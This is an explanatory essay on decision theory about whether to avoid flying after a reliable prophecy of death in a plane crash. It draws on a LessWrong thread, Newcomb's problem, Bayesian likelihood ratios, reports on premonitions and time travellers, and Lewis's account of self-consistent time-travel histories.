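# Should you avoid flying after a reliable prophecy that you will die in a plane crash?

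## The plane-crash prophecy and the ideas needed to analyse it

The plane-crash prophecy is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Someone who can see the future, perhaps a time traveller, tells you that you will die in a plane crash, and you have good reason to believe it. Should you stop flying? A *prophecy* here is a statement about your own future from a source you have reason to think reliable. Most people's first impulse would be to stay on the ground. The *futility argument* against doing so is that the foretold event will happen, so nothing done to prevent it is worth doing. Some people accept that the event will happen but would still refuse to board. They think this refusal follows from a general way of deciding, which also determines what they would do in several better-known puzzles about prediction.

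### The comment thread

The puzzle arose on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" of 25 August 2007. The post is about vitalism, the old doctrine that living matter moves because it contains a special force, the *élan vital*. Yudkowsky complained that the doctrine fitted any observation. One could answer "élan vital" to every question about why a body had done something, but the answer did not help predict what the body would do next.

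Later in the discussion, aspera described a family argument about fate (*All of aspera's Comments + Replies*). The husband of aspera's mother believed that our actions have no influence on how we die. He said that if you were meant to die in a plane crash and avoided flying, a plane would end up crashing into you. aspera replied that the belief should show up in plane-crash statistics, and that he acted against it every time he went to a doctor. He answered that you can't apply numbers to such things, and that one shouldn't tempt fate. The statistical reply is a good one, because if avoiding flights made no difference, people who never fly would die in plane crashes about as often as people who fly every week.

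A user called MugaSofer then granted the fatalist part of his case. If you somehow knew, through time travel for instance, that you would die in a plane crash, avoiding flights would presumably end with a plane crashing on you as you walked down the street. MugaSofer concluded that you need not try very hard when you know an attempt will fail, but that it is reasonable to keep away from danger when you don't know.

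Another user, wedrifid, accepted the premise but rejected the moral. wedrifid would "go ahead and try very hard despite knowing it is futile" under most kinds of foreknowledge, including most forms of time travel in which nobody can change the past. MugaSofer objected that the prophecy ought to raise your estimate of the chance of dying in a crash, whatever precautions you took. wedrifid agreed, and also accepted that the precautions would not be worth taking by an ordinary calculation with the new estimate. wedrifid would still take them, because a person who does so is less likely to hear such a prophecy in the first place. MugaSofer asked why anyone should do something that brings a worse expected result, and the two never settled the question.

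They were also picturing slightly different prophecies. When a third user pointed out that you might live considerably longer if you gave planes fewer chances to hit you, MugaSofer replied that the prophecy was supposed to include a date. wedrifid also didn't want the argument to depend on delaying death, but for a different reason, and proposed assuming a prediction that already accounted for everything you would do.

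Two remarks from the thread matter most. wedrifid wished for a simple chart of where people stand on the standard puzzles, so that new cases could be placed on it directly. The example was a person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem (set out below) but both boxes in the version with transparent boxes. To be consistent, wedrifid wrote, such a person would "not bother with flight-risk avoidance". This was an aside, offered without proof, and it is a bold claim because it implies that your choices in the two box problems would commit you to an answer about flying.

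The other remark, by aspera, is also about the relative. He cannot tell which death is meant for whom, but he can say afterwards that whatever happened was fated, so aspera called his view a "perfectly uninformative hypothesis". MugaSofer did not dispute this, saying that a man who could make such predictions would be right, but that this man couldn't. Yudkowsky's complaint about the élan vital applies here almost unchanged. Fatalism also differs from prophecy in this respect, because believing that you will die somehow gives you no reason to change any plan, whereas a reliable statement that you will die in a plane crash might.

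### Beliefs, values and rules for choosing

wedrifid and MugaSofer took a good deal of vocabulary for granted. Most of it fits into one small example about rain, with invented numbers.

A *credence* is how probable an agent takes something to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose you recorded the weather on 100 mornings and it rained on 30 of them. When you wake up, before you look outside, your credence in rain is 0.3.

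A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. If 40 of the 100 mornings were dark and it rained on 24 of those, the probability of rain given a dark sky is 24/40, or 0.6. If it also rained on 6 of the 60 bright mornings, the probability of rain given a bright sky is 6/60, or 0.1. Once you open the curtains and see the sky, your credence in rain should move from 0.3 to one of these two figures.

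The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by your credence that it will occur. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a value of −1 and getting soaked has a value of −5. On a dark morning, when your credence in rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × −5 = −3, so carrying it is better, at −1. On a bright morning, when your credence in rain is 0.1, leaving it behind is better, at −0.5.

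A *decision algorithm* is the rule an agent uses to turn its beliefs and aims into a choice. In the umbrella example, the rule is "carry the umbrella if your credence in rain is above 1 in 5", because at 1 in 5 carrying it and leaving it behind have equal expected value. Anyone who knew your rule and your credence could predict your choice. The puzzles about predictors rely on this kind of prediction, which doesn't require time travel.

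Disagreement starts when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose the early stages of an illness give people a taste for salty soup, which is itself harmless. Of those who order the soup, 30 per cent have the illness, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. Having the soup is worth 1 to you, and having the illness is worth −100.

According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best. Ordering soup does not make anyone ill, so you should use the same credence *p* that you are already ill for both acts. The expected value of ordering is then 1 − 100*p* and that of abstaining is −100*p*. Ordering is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so you should order the soup.

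Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Given that you order the soup, your chance of being ill is 0.3 and the expected value is 1 − 30 = −29. Given that you abstain, it is −10, so EDT favours going without. Critics call this silly, but EDT's defenders reply that if you have already noticed that you are longing for soup, ordering it gives you no further evidence about whether you are ill, and the two theories then agree. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on what you know when you choose, and the prophecy changes what you know.

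A third approach is *policy choice*, in which you follow whichever rule for responding to every possible message is best as judged before any message arrives. Suppose a thief in your town takes bicycles and leaves notes offering to return them for 20. Your bicycle is worth 100 to you, so once you have the note, paying seems to gain you 80. But suppose the thief also knows the townspeople well and tries to rob only those who would pay. Judged in advance, the rule "pay" costs you 20 each time the thief comes round, while the rule "never pay" costs you nothing. Under policy choice, you therefore never pay, even on the rare occasion when the thief misjudges you and takes your bicycle.

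The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a family of non-standard decision theories built around an agent's dispositions. The family includes functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Functional decision theory and the related updateless decision theory both use policy choice in the sense given here.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you face two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor of superhuman intelligence, usually called Omega, forecast your choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box and left the box empty if it expected you to two-box. Its forecasts are almost always right, and nothing you do now will change what is in the box.

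| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends two-boxing. Your choice cannot affect whether the box is full, so your credence *p* that it is full is the same for both options. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*.

EDT recommends one-boxing. Suppose Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, whether people one-box or two-box. Given that you one-box, the chance of a full box is 0.99 and the expected sum is $990,000. Given that you two-box, the chance is 0.01 and the expected sum is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected sum as long as Omega is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

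Policy choice also favours one-boxing, but for a different reason. You compare the rules "take one box" and "take both" from the standpoint you had before Omega made its forecast. People who follow the first rule usually find a million dollars in the opaque box, and people who follow the second usually find it empty, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000. Policy choice agrees with EDT here because the opaque box is shut, so you learn nothing between the forecast and the choice that EDT would take into account and policy choice would set aside. Transparent boxes and prophecies both give you such information before you choose, so the two approaches can then disagree.

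Yudkowsky's post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* presents the two sides in a short dialogue. The two-boxer reasons from the table that if the box is already full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and that leaving the thousand dollars behind is a loss whether the box is full or empty. The one-boxer asks, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The two-boxer replies that it is not their fault that Omega rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about it.

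A causal decision theorist can admit that it would have been better to be a one-boxer yesterday. But Schwarz rejects the argument that one-boxers do better overall because the two dispositions lead to different results only in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers win. He asks why the results should differ only there, and offers a counterexample, Newcomb's Revenge, which has one transparent and one opaque box. More generally, a policy's value depends on which situations you expect to meet and how likely each one is. MugaSofer made a similar complaint in the thread. Another user had defended paying up in a related puzzle by saying that people with that habit come out ahead on average, and MugaSofer answered that they do so only if they regularly encounter such bets.

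### The choice without a prophecy

Nobody in the thread supplied any numbers for the plane crash, so the relative who told aspera that numbers don't apply had a point to that extent. The following figures are invented, and every worked example about the prophecy will use them.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| *f*, chance of dying in a plane crash if you fly | 1 in 100,000 |
| *g*, chance of dying in a plane crash if you do not fly (an aircraft falls on you) | 1 in 10,000,000 |
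| Value of the trip | 1 |
| Value of survival, *L* | 1,000 |
| Value of death | 0 |

Both *f* and *g* are conditional probabilities, and *g* is small but not zero, because a person who never boards an aircraft can still die in a crash. In examples with a prophet, the prophet always speaks if a crash death is coming. Sometimes the prophet also speaks when no such death is coming. The rate at which this happens is the *false-alarm rate*, *e*, which varies from one example to another.

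Now suppose that nobody has prophesied anything and you are deciding whether to take the trip. If you fly, you get the trip, worth 1, and survive with probability 1 − *f*:

expected utility of flying = 1 + 1,000 × (1 − 0.00001) = 1,000.99

If you stay at home you lose the trip and survive with probability 1 − *g*:

expected utility of staying = 1,000 × (1 − 0.0000001) = 999.9999

You should fly, by a margin of about 0.99. This assumes the trip is worth 1 even to a passenger who dies on it, but dropping that assumption would change the margin only in the fifth decimal place. A shorter way to get the same result is to compare what you gain and lose by not flying. You lower your chance of death by *f* − *g*, which is worth 1,000 × (*f* − *g*) = 0.0099, or about 0.01. You lose the trip, which is worth 1, roughly a hundred times as much.

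CDT, EDT and policy choice all give this advice, provided that your decision to fly gives you no evidence about the flight beyond the ordinary risk. Avoiding the flight would be better only if flying raised your chance of death by more than 1 in 1,000 compared with staying at home. A large *f* would not be enough by itself, because if news from the future raised your chance of a crash death equally whether you flew or stayed at home, the difference would be as small as before and the trip would still be worth taking.

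## Establishing what the prophecy tells you

The calculation above used two chances of dying in a crash, *f* if you fly and *g* if you stay at home. A prophecy might raise both enormously or leave both unchanged. To find out which, you need to know what the prophet said and how they came to say it.

### What to ask the prophet

A prophet can name the means of death, the time, or both. "You will die in a plane crash" gives only the means, so you could hear it at thirty, fly every week and not die in a crash until you are ninety. It also implies that nothing else will kill you, including car accidents and cancer. "You will die on 3 May" gives only the time, and it makes you more likely to die that day of anything that kills people at short notice, including a plane crash. "You will die in a plane crash on 3 May" gives both, and everyone will know by 4 May whether it was true.

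The time matters because *f* and *g* have to cover the same period as the prophecy. If the foretold crash falls on the day of your trip, *f* and *g* should be the chances for a single trip. If the prophecy gives no date, they should be the chances over the rest of your life, for someone who flies and for someone who doesn't. The examples below assume that the periods match.

How the prophet knows also matters. A time traveller who has read the accident report has *foreknowledge*, which is knowledge of a future event that the event itself caused. The crash in the report happened after you heard the prophecy and took any precautions, so those precautions don't make the report out of date.

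A prophet might instead have predicted your death from knowledge of you, as Omega predicts your choice in Newcomb's problem. You would then need to find out whether the prediction allowed for your hearing it. For example, a mechanic might know that you take the same badly maintained aircraft every Friday and expect it to kill you. The prediction may no longer hold once you have heard the warning, because you can change your plans.

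An insurer could estimate your chances from general risks, such as the accident record of the airline you use. Such an estimate applies to people who fly with that airline, and you can leave that group by not flying. It would also hardly ever justify saying "you will die in a plane crash". With the invented value of *f*, even someone who flew every day for fifty years would have about a 17 per cent chance of dying that way.

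Finally, the prophet may only say that the death is "meant" to happen, as aspera's relative did. It then helps to ask whether the prophet would have said anything different to someone who was going to die in bed.

### The likelihood ratio

That last question works for every kind of prophet, and you can put a number on the answer. The *likelihood ratio* of a message is how often it comes when a crash death is coming, divided by how often it comes when none is:

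likelihood ratio = P(message | crash death) / P(message | no crash death)

Hearing the message should raise your credence in a crash death if the ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1. In the worked examples, the prophet always speaks when a crash death is coming, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is the false-alarm rate *e*, so the ratio is 1/*e*.

Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a new probability. Its simplest form uses odds: multiply the odds you gave before the message by the likelihood ratio, and you have the odds you should give after it. If you fly, the odds of a crash death before any prophecy are 1 to 99,999. A prophet with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, so the new odds are 10,000 to 99,999. That is about 1 to 10, or a 9 per cent chance. The same result comes from the formula

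P(crash death | message, fly) = *f* / (*f* + *e* × (1 − *f*))

and replacing *f* with *g* gives the chance if you stay at home.

It may be easier to count people. Suppose 10 million people fly, another 10 million stay at home, and the prophet watches them all.

| False-alarm rate *e* | Choice | Crash deaths, all foretold | False alarms | Chance that a warned person dies in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
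| 1 in 10,000 | Fly | 100 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Stay | 1 | about 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Fly | 100 | about 1 | about 99% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Stay | 1 | about 1 | about 50% |

Crash deaths are so rare that even a very low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. If a prophet wrongly alarms only one person in 10,000, ten out of every eleven flyers who hear the prophecy will land safely. As a rule of thumb, a prophecy is more likely true than false only if false alarms are rarer than the event. That means an *e* below 1 in 100,000 for someone who flies, and below 1 in 10 million for someone who stays at home.

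These figures assume that the prophet gives false alarms equally often to people who fly and people who don't. If the false alarms went mainly to flyers, a flyer who received the prophecy should believe it less, and a non-flyer should believe it more. Hearing no prophecy is more informative than hearing one, because this prophet never misses a crash death, so anyone who hears nothing will not die in a crash.

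Suppose a man stands at the departure gates and tells every passenger that they will die in a plane crash. Whenever a plane crashes, he will have predicted every victim's death, and the bereaved may well remember him. But he also gives the warning to everyone who lands safely, so his false-alarm rate is 1. His likelihood ratio is therefore also 1, and your chance of dying if you board is still 1 in 100,000. He has made an *uninformative prediction*, one that he would have made equally often whatever was going to happen. You need to know what he told the survivors as well as the victims to judge whether his prophecy is informative.

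### Two ways a prediction can fail to settle the choice

Some predictions don't bear on whether the event will happen. "Whatever is meant to happen will happen" is true whether you die in a crash or in bed. This was aspera's objection to the relative's "perfectly uninformative" hypothesis. After you hear such a prediction, your chances are still *f* and *g*, so you should do whatever you would have done anyway.

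A prediction can also be highly informative about the event and still leave out how the event depends on what you do. Write *p*(fly) and *p*(stay) for your chances of a crash death under each option once you have heard the prophet. With the values used so far, the advantage of flying is

[1 + 1,000 × (1 − *p*(fly))] − 1,000 × (1 − *p*(stay)) = 1 − 1,000 × (*p*(fly) − *p*(stay))

As before, only the difference between the two chances matters. Suppose a reliable prophet tells you that you have a 50 per cent chance of dying in a plane crash, and you currently think you are as likely to fly as to stay. That 50 per cent is then the average of *p*(fly) and *p*(stay), and very different pairs of numbers have the same average.

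| *p*(fly) | *p*(stay) | Overall chance | Advantage of flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | +1 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | −999 |

Someone in the top row's situation should take the trip, while someone in the bottom row's situation should stay at home, almost no matter what they would miss. The prophet's 50 per cent figure is consistent with both rows, and a more exact overall figure would be consistent with just as many pairs.

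The earlier table showed a difference, for instance between 9 per cent and 0.1 per cent. That difference came from *f* and *g*, which you knew before you met the prophet, and from the assumption, which the prophet didn't supply either, that false alarms are equally common among flyers and non-flyers.

If the prophet can't be wrong, your chance of dying in a plane crash is 100 per cent given that you fly and 100 per cent given that you stay at home. But you still don't know whether, if you board and die, staying at home would have saved you. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ on whether you need to know that.

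The relative did the opposite. He held that avoiding planes makes no difference to whether people die, but he didn't say who is going to die. If crash statistics did not count against his view, you should always fly, because the trip is worth something and staying at home would protect nobody.

### How far to trust a prophet

You have to estimate *e* for each speaker, allowing for the possibility that the speaker is lying, joking or ill. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a stranger claims to come from the future, and you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that this is true. Suppose also that one impostor in ten would tell you that you will die in a plane crash, while a genuine traveller would say so only if it were true. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.00001, so the prophecy should barely change your estimate of the risk. To get the false-alarm rate down to 1 in 10,000,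 you would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the stranger was genuine before you heard the prophecy.

David Hume made a similar comparison in the eighteenth century. He thought testimony should persuade us of a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle. Sorensen (2009), in *Time Travel, Parahistory and Hume*, imagines travelling back in time to visit Hume and telling him about the journey, and fears that Hume would use this reasoning to reject the story.

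Even one in a million may be too high. *Searching the Internet for evidence of time travelers* (Nemiroff and Wilson, 2013) looked for tweets and search queries that mentioned things before anyone could have known about them, and asked time travellers to reply by email or tweet before the date of the request. It found no time travellers. Stephen Hawking had earlier tried something similar by holding a party and publishing the invitation only afterwards. *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that every experiment of this type has failed.

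None of this shows that time travel is impossible, as Nemiroff and Wilson acknowledge. In *Is Time Travel Possible*, an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Alasdair Richmond compares a physically realistic time machine to a moving staircase, which can take you only to places where the staircase exists. If nobody has built such a machine yet, visitors can't reach us. That would explain why there are no time travellers here, but it is hardly a reason to believe someone who claims to be one. Richmond suspects he is friendlier to time travel than most people, yet he puts his probability for actual *causal loops*, in which an event helps to cause itself, very close to zero. A crash would be part of a causal loop if news of it travelled back in time to you and your reaction helped to cause it.

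A real prophet could overcome these odds by first predicting other things correctly. If an impostor would get a certain kind of prediction right one time in a hundred, each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the speaker is genuine by up to 100. Five in a row could raise those odds from one in a million to about 10,000 to 1 in favour.

John Titor offered the public a test of this kind. Richmond's *Time Travel Testimony and the 'John Titor' Fiasco* (2010) describes internet posts that appeared under that name and an earlier alias from around 1998 until March 2001. The poster claimed to have travelled from 2036 to fetch an IBM 5100, an early desktop computer, from 1975. He predicted that the millennium computer bug would cause a disaster, with people freezing to death on the highways. He also predicted that the Olympics would be cancelled after 2004, and that an American civil war would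 begin to show in 2004 and 2005 and be indisputable by 2008. None of it happened, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Curious Case of John Titor* calls the story an internet hoax.

Richmond told Marshall that some of Titor's admirers kept believing him and began to say he had come from one of many futures. That would explain his failed predictions, but it would also mean that his memories are a guide to your future only to the extent that it resembles his, and nobody knows how closely it does. If a traveller had watched you die in some other history, their report would be closer to the insurer's estimate than to foreknowledge.

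Richmond also doubts that many of the devotees believed what they said. He suggests that people who expected a nuclear war and thought they could avert or escape it would do so instead of blogging about it. He contrasts them with the listeners to Orson Welles's radio drama who fled from the Martians. Those listeners formed their belief badly, but they acted on it. A large following is therefore poor evidence for a prophet, since some of the followers may not believe the prophet.

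In the late 1960s, the psychiatrist John Barker and the journalist Peter Fairley set up a Premonitions Bureau and invited the British public to send in premonitions before the predicted events. Prospect's *The journalists who predicted the future* reports that the two men counted 18 successes among the first year's 723 predictions. Columbia Magazine's *Can Psychic Visions Save Us?* says the 18 came true only "to some extent".

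That is a success rate of 2.5 per cent. It corresponds to the last column of the table above, the share of warnings that prove true, and not to the false-alarm rate. A likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often the same predictions would have matched the news by luck, and if the matching was loose enough, luck alone could easily produce 2.5 per cent. Two contributors, Kathleen Middleton and Alan Hencher, accounted for 12 of the 18 successes. This is the most interesting figure in the record, but its strength as evidence depends on how many predictions the pair sent in, and it is weaker because Barker and Fairley could pick them out only after seeing the results.

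One of Hencher's calls shows how hard it is to score his predictions. *A data bank for the nation's dreams and visions* prints a review by Wiseman with an extract from Sam Knight's book on the bureau. In the extract, Hencher rang Barker on 21 March 1967 to predict the crash of a Caravelle jet. He said it would get into trouble over mountains soon after take-off, with 123 or 124 people on board and one survivor. An airliner later hit a hill near Nicosia, and the *Evening Standard* headline gave 124 dead. But the plane was a Britannia turboprop coming in to land after almost ten hours in the air. It carried 130 people, and the final death toll was 126. If you count this as a hit, you should also count all the other crashes that would have fitted about as well, and the more of those there are, the higher Hencher's false-alarm rate becomes.

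People still seem to give premonitions a good deal of weight. Morewedge and Norton, in *When Dreaming Is Believing*, asked 182 commuters at a Boston station to imagine one of four events on the night before a flight and rate how likely they would be to avoid flying, from 0 to 4. The average was 1.25 for a dream of the plane crashing, 1.28 for a real crash on the same route, 0.94 for a government warning of a high risk of terrorism, and 0.56 for thinking about a crash while awake. These are answers about imagined events, and even the higher averages are well below the middle of the scale, but the dream affected the ratings about as much as the real crash did. In an interview reported in WGBH's *research finds strong belief in the wisdom of dreams* (2015), Norton compared the dreams that people say came true with the number of dreams they have had in their lives. One dream a night for fifty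 years makes about 18,000, so a few should come true by chance.

The theologian Randal Rauser polled his Twitter readers on a more detailed case. You wake from an unusually vivid nightmare in which your flight crashes. At the airport, a woman you have never met tells you not to get on the plane and hurries away. Rebooking would cost you almost nothing. About two-thirds of respondents said they would not board or were not sure. The poll was informal and reached only those who happened to see it, so we can't infer from it what people in general would do, let alone what they should do.

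Rauser thinks it reasonable not to board, because the harm from waiting is so small compared with the harm from a crash. He adds that you can rationally suspect clairvoyance without knowing how it works. He is right that you can estimate a likelihood ratio without knowing the mechanism, but you do need some idea of the frequencies. Suppose, generously, that such nightmares are twice as common before flights that crash, and that such strangers are ten times as common. If the two are independent, the ratios multiply to 20 and your risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. On the values used here, it would then be worth rebooking if the delay reduced the trip's value by less than about a fifth. But if neither the dream nor the woman has any connection with the state of the aircraft, the ratio is 1 and rebooking doesn't change your risk.

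Rauser's stranger also differs from the prophet in the puzzle because she warned you about one particular plane, which suggests that you would be safe on the next. The prophet has told you that you will die in a plane crash, without identifying a plane that you could avoid.

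## Listing the histories that fit the prophecy and weighing them

Suppose the prophet is a time traveller who has read the report of your accident. The crash will happen, because otherwise there would have been no report to read. But the prophet hasn't told you whether you will be in the plane or on the ground beneath it.

To work out how likely each of these is, you need to list the *self-consistent histories*. A self-consistent history is a complete course of events, including the prophecy and your response to it, that contains no contradictions.

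### Lewis and Novikov on consistency

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis 1976) argues that time travel is strange but possible, and that it doesn't require anyone to change the past. In the philosopher David Lewis's example, Tim hates his grandfather, travels back to 1920 and sets out to shoot him one day in 1921. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear view at twenty yards. But Grandfather died in bed in 1957, so we know that Tim fails, "for some commonplace reason". Perhaps a noise distracts him, or he loses his nerve. There was only one 1921, and Grandfather survived it. If Tim had killed him then, Grandfather would have both died and not died that year, which is impossible.

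Tim still takes part in the past. He buys the rifle and rents a room on Grandfather's route, and history always contained those events. He makes the past different from how it would have been without him, but there is no earlier version of 1921 for him to replace. Lewis thinks the same is true of the future. If you cancel a flight, you help to make the only future what it is, rather than replacing a future in which you fly with one in which you stay at home. After a true prophecy, you are in much the same position as Tim, because whatever you do about the crash is already part of the history the traveller read about.

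Lewis holds that Tim can kill Grandfather in one sense and can't in another. Tim's success is compatible with the facts about his rifle and his aim, but not with a wider set of facts that includes Grandfather's death in 1957. Lewis compares this with his own ability to speak Finnish. His larynx, unlike an ape's, can produce the sounds, but he has never learned the language.

Kadri Vihvelin objects to this, as Wasserman (2026) reports in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel: 50 Years Later*. She argues that we normally count something as an option only if we would, or at least might, succeed if we tried, and Tim would fail whatever he tried. Wasserman agrees that Tim can't do it in the ordinary sense, and suggests that you have an ability only if using it is compatible with your own causal history. All three philosophers accept that time travel is possible and that Tim fails, so their disagreement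 about the word "can" doesn't change the list of consistent histories.

Physicists have a similar principle, named after Igor Novikov, that only self-consistent sequences of events occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics* gives an example in which nothing has to intervene to prevent a contradiction. You photograph whatever comes out of a time machine, develop the film and send the negative back, so that the negative is the object you photographed. A negative reverses light and dark, so a dark film would have to be light, and vice versa. But a shade of grey can be its own negative, and a film that is uniformly that shade creates no contradiction.

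Mathematicians call such a value, one that a process leaves unchanged, a *fixed point*. If the shade of the negative depends continuously on the shade of the object, at least one fixed point must exist.

Some imaginary devices have no fixed point. The encyclopedia describes a pointer that can take any value between 0 and 1, but not 0 or 1. A machine looks at the pointer that arrives from the future and sets the younger pointer to half that value. Only 0 is half of itself, and the pointer can't be set to 0, so no history is consistent. A person determined to prove the prophet wrong might be a device of this kind, so a traveller might not be able to deliver the prophecy at all.

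Often, more than one history is consistent. Yudkowsky's 2012 post *Causal Universes* illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each tick depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He changes the rules so that one cell copies its own state from the following tick. A history of a 4-by-4 grid over three ticks takes 48 bits, so there are 2^48 candidates, or about 281 trillion. A cluster of computers could check them all and discard those that break the rules. From the same starting grid, the time-travelling cell can be alive in one permitted history and dead in another, so the rules together don't determine what happens, even though each one is deterministic.

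The encyclopedia has a similar example in which a single particle enters a region containing time loops. The laws permit infinitely many histories, which differ in how often the particle collides with itself, but they don't assign probabilities to those histories. To know which consistent history you are probably in, you therefore need another rule for weighing them.

### The histories for the plane

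You have heard that you will die in a plane crash. Three kinds of history fit that:

- You fly, and the plane crashes.
- You avoid planes, and one falls on you.
- You fly or stay at home, and no crash kills you, because the report was false or you misunderstood it.

The traveller may be lying, or may have read about someone else with your name. One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested faking your own death in a crash and leaving the evidence for the traveller to find. In that history the traveller is honest and has read a real document, but you are still alive. No possible history includes both a true account of your death in a crash and your death in bed.

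Your precautions might even help cause your death. Suppose you take the train because of the prophecy, and an aircraft hits the station while you are on the platform. This is a causal loop, because your death leads to the report, which leads to the prophecy, which leads you to the station. Lewis says that each event in such a loop has a cause elsewhere in the loop, but the loop as a whole may have no explanation. He finds this no worse than the lack of explanation for the Big Bang or the decay of an atom, which most people already accept.

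*Is some backwards time travel inexplicable?* defends time travel against the charge that such loops make it incomprehensible. It also distinguishes closed loops, which have no causes or effects outside themselves, from open ones. The loop at the station is open, because you, the train and the aircraft all have ordinary causes outside it. An aircraft could still have hit the station without the prophecy, and we know roughly how often aircraft hit things on the ground, so ordinary accident rates are a reasonable starting point for weighing the histories.

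### How likely it is that you will fly

The invented accident rates are *f* = 1 in 100,000 if you fly and *g* = 1 in 10 million if you don't. Suppose for now that the report is certainly true, and that you would otherwise think yourself equally likely to fly or stay at home. Your chance of flying, given that you will die in a crash, is

P(fly | crash death) = ½*f* / (½*f* + ½*g*) = *f* / (*f* + *g*) = 100/101

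or about 99 per cent.

Of the 20 million people in the earlier table, half flew and half stayed at home. Plane crashes killed 100 of the flyers and 1 of the people who stayed at home. If all you know is that you are one of those 101 people, you are very probably one of the flyers.

The prophecy is therefore evidence about your choice as well as your death, which is odd because the choice is still yours to make. Causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) disagree about how to use this evidence.

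The 99 per cent figure depends on starting with even odds. The prophecy multiplies the odds that you will fly by *f*/*g*, which is 100. The starting odds should be those of a person who has just heard the prophecy, since the news may put you off flying. Suppose only 1 in 100 people like you would still fly after hearing it. The odds are then 1 to 99 before you take account of the crash and 100 to 99 afterwards, so you have about a 50 per cent chance of flying. If only 1 in 10,000 would still fly, the chance is about 1 per cent. Someone who is almost certain never to board a plane again should therefore expect to die on the ground, provided they are sure that the prophecy is true.

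You will rarely be that sure. The next table goes back to even starting odds and includes false reports at the false-alarm rate *e* from before.

| History, given that you have heard the prophecy | *e* = 0 | *e* = 1 in 10 million | *e* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You fly and die in a crash | 99.0% | 97.1% | 4.8% |
| You stay and an aircraft kills you | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| You fly and the report is false | 0 | 1.0% | 47.6% |
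| You stay and the report is false | 0 | 1.0% | 47.6% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the prophecy raises your chance of flying only slightly, to about 52 per cent, because most prophecies are then false alarms, and false alarms are equally likely whether or not you fly.

### Two rules for weighing histories

These calculations gave every history its usual chance, excluded those that conflict with what you know, and compared the rest. Some commenters in the thread considered another possibility, in which events run at their usual chances until the forbidden ending is about to happen, when something prevents it. We can call the first approach the *whole-history rule* and the second the *last-step rule*.

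A sea crossing shows the difference. If you are going to die in a plane crash, you won't die at sea, so you might feel free to make a voyage you would normally refuse. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a storm. In a storm, 99 per cent of passengers die and the other 1 per cent survive with injuries. In calm weather everybody arrives unhurt. A source that can't be wrong has told you that you won't die at sea. How likely are you to get hurt?

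| Outcome | Usual chance | Whole-history rule | Last-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, unhurt | 50% | 99.0% | 50% |
| Storm, injured | 0.5% | 1.0% | 50% |
| Storm, dead | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |

Under the whole-history rule, you remove the 49.5 per cent of cases in which you die. The remaining 50.5 per cent includes the 0.5 per cent in which you are injured, so your chance of injury is 0.5/50.5, or 1 in 101. The chance of a storm also falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent, because most people who come home alive had calm weather.

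Under the last-step rule, the storm keeps its 50 per cent chance. If it comes, you can't die, so you must be one of the injured. Your overall chance of injury is therefore 50 per cent.

The gap between the two rules grows if you keep sailing. Suppose the prophecy covers *N* crossings, and that you recover from any injury in time for the next one. Before you allow for the prophecy, your chance of meeting no storms is (1/2)^*N*, and your chance of surviving every crossing is (101/200)^*N*. Under the whole-history rule, you divide the first by the second, so your chance of escaping unhurt every time is (100/101)^*N*. That is about 91 per cent for ten crossings, and it doesn't fall below a half until the seventieth. Under the last-step rule it is (1/2)^*N*, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten crossings, the same as if you had never heard the prophecy, because this rule replaces deaths with injuries but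 leaves the chance of a storm unchanged.

If a large number of people made ten crossings each without any prophecy, about one in 930 would survive, and about 91 per cent of those survivors would never have met a storm. Hearing that you will survive tells you that you are probably one of those who never meet a storm. The prophecy doesn't change the weather, though the whole-history result sounds too good because it seems as if the prophecy kept storms away.

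If the prophecy is simply a true piece of information, the whole-history rule is conditional probability, and leaving the chance of a storm at 50 per cent would be a mistake. The commenter who first got the 50 per cent figure conceded this, but still wondered what would happen to someone who took the risk repeatedly. That is a fair question, because the last-step rule could be right about a different sort of world. Suppose a guardian lets every storm run its course and then pulls you out of the water, hurt but alive. Half of your crossings would then end in injury, and you would be right to expect that.

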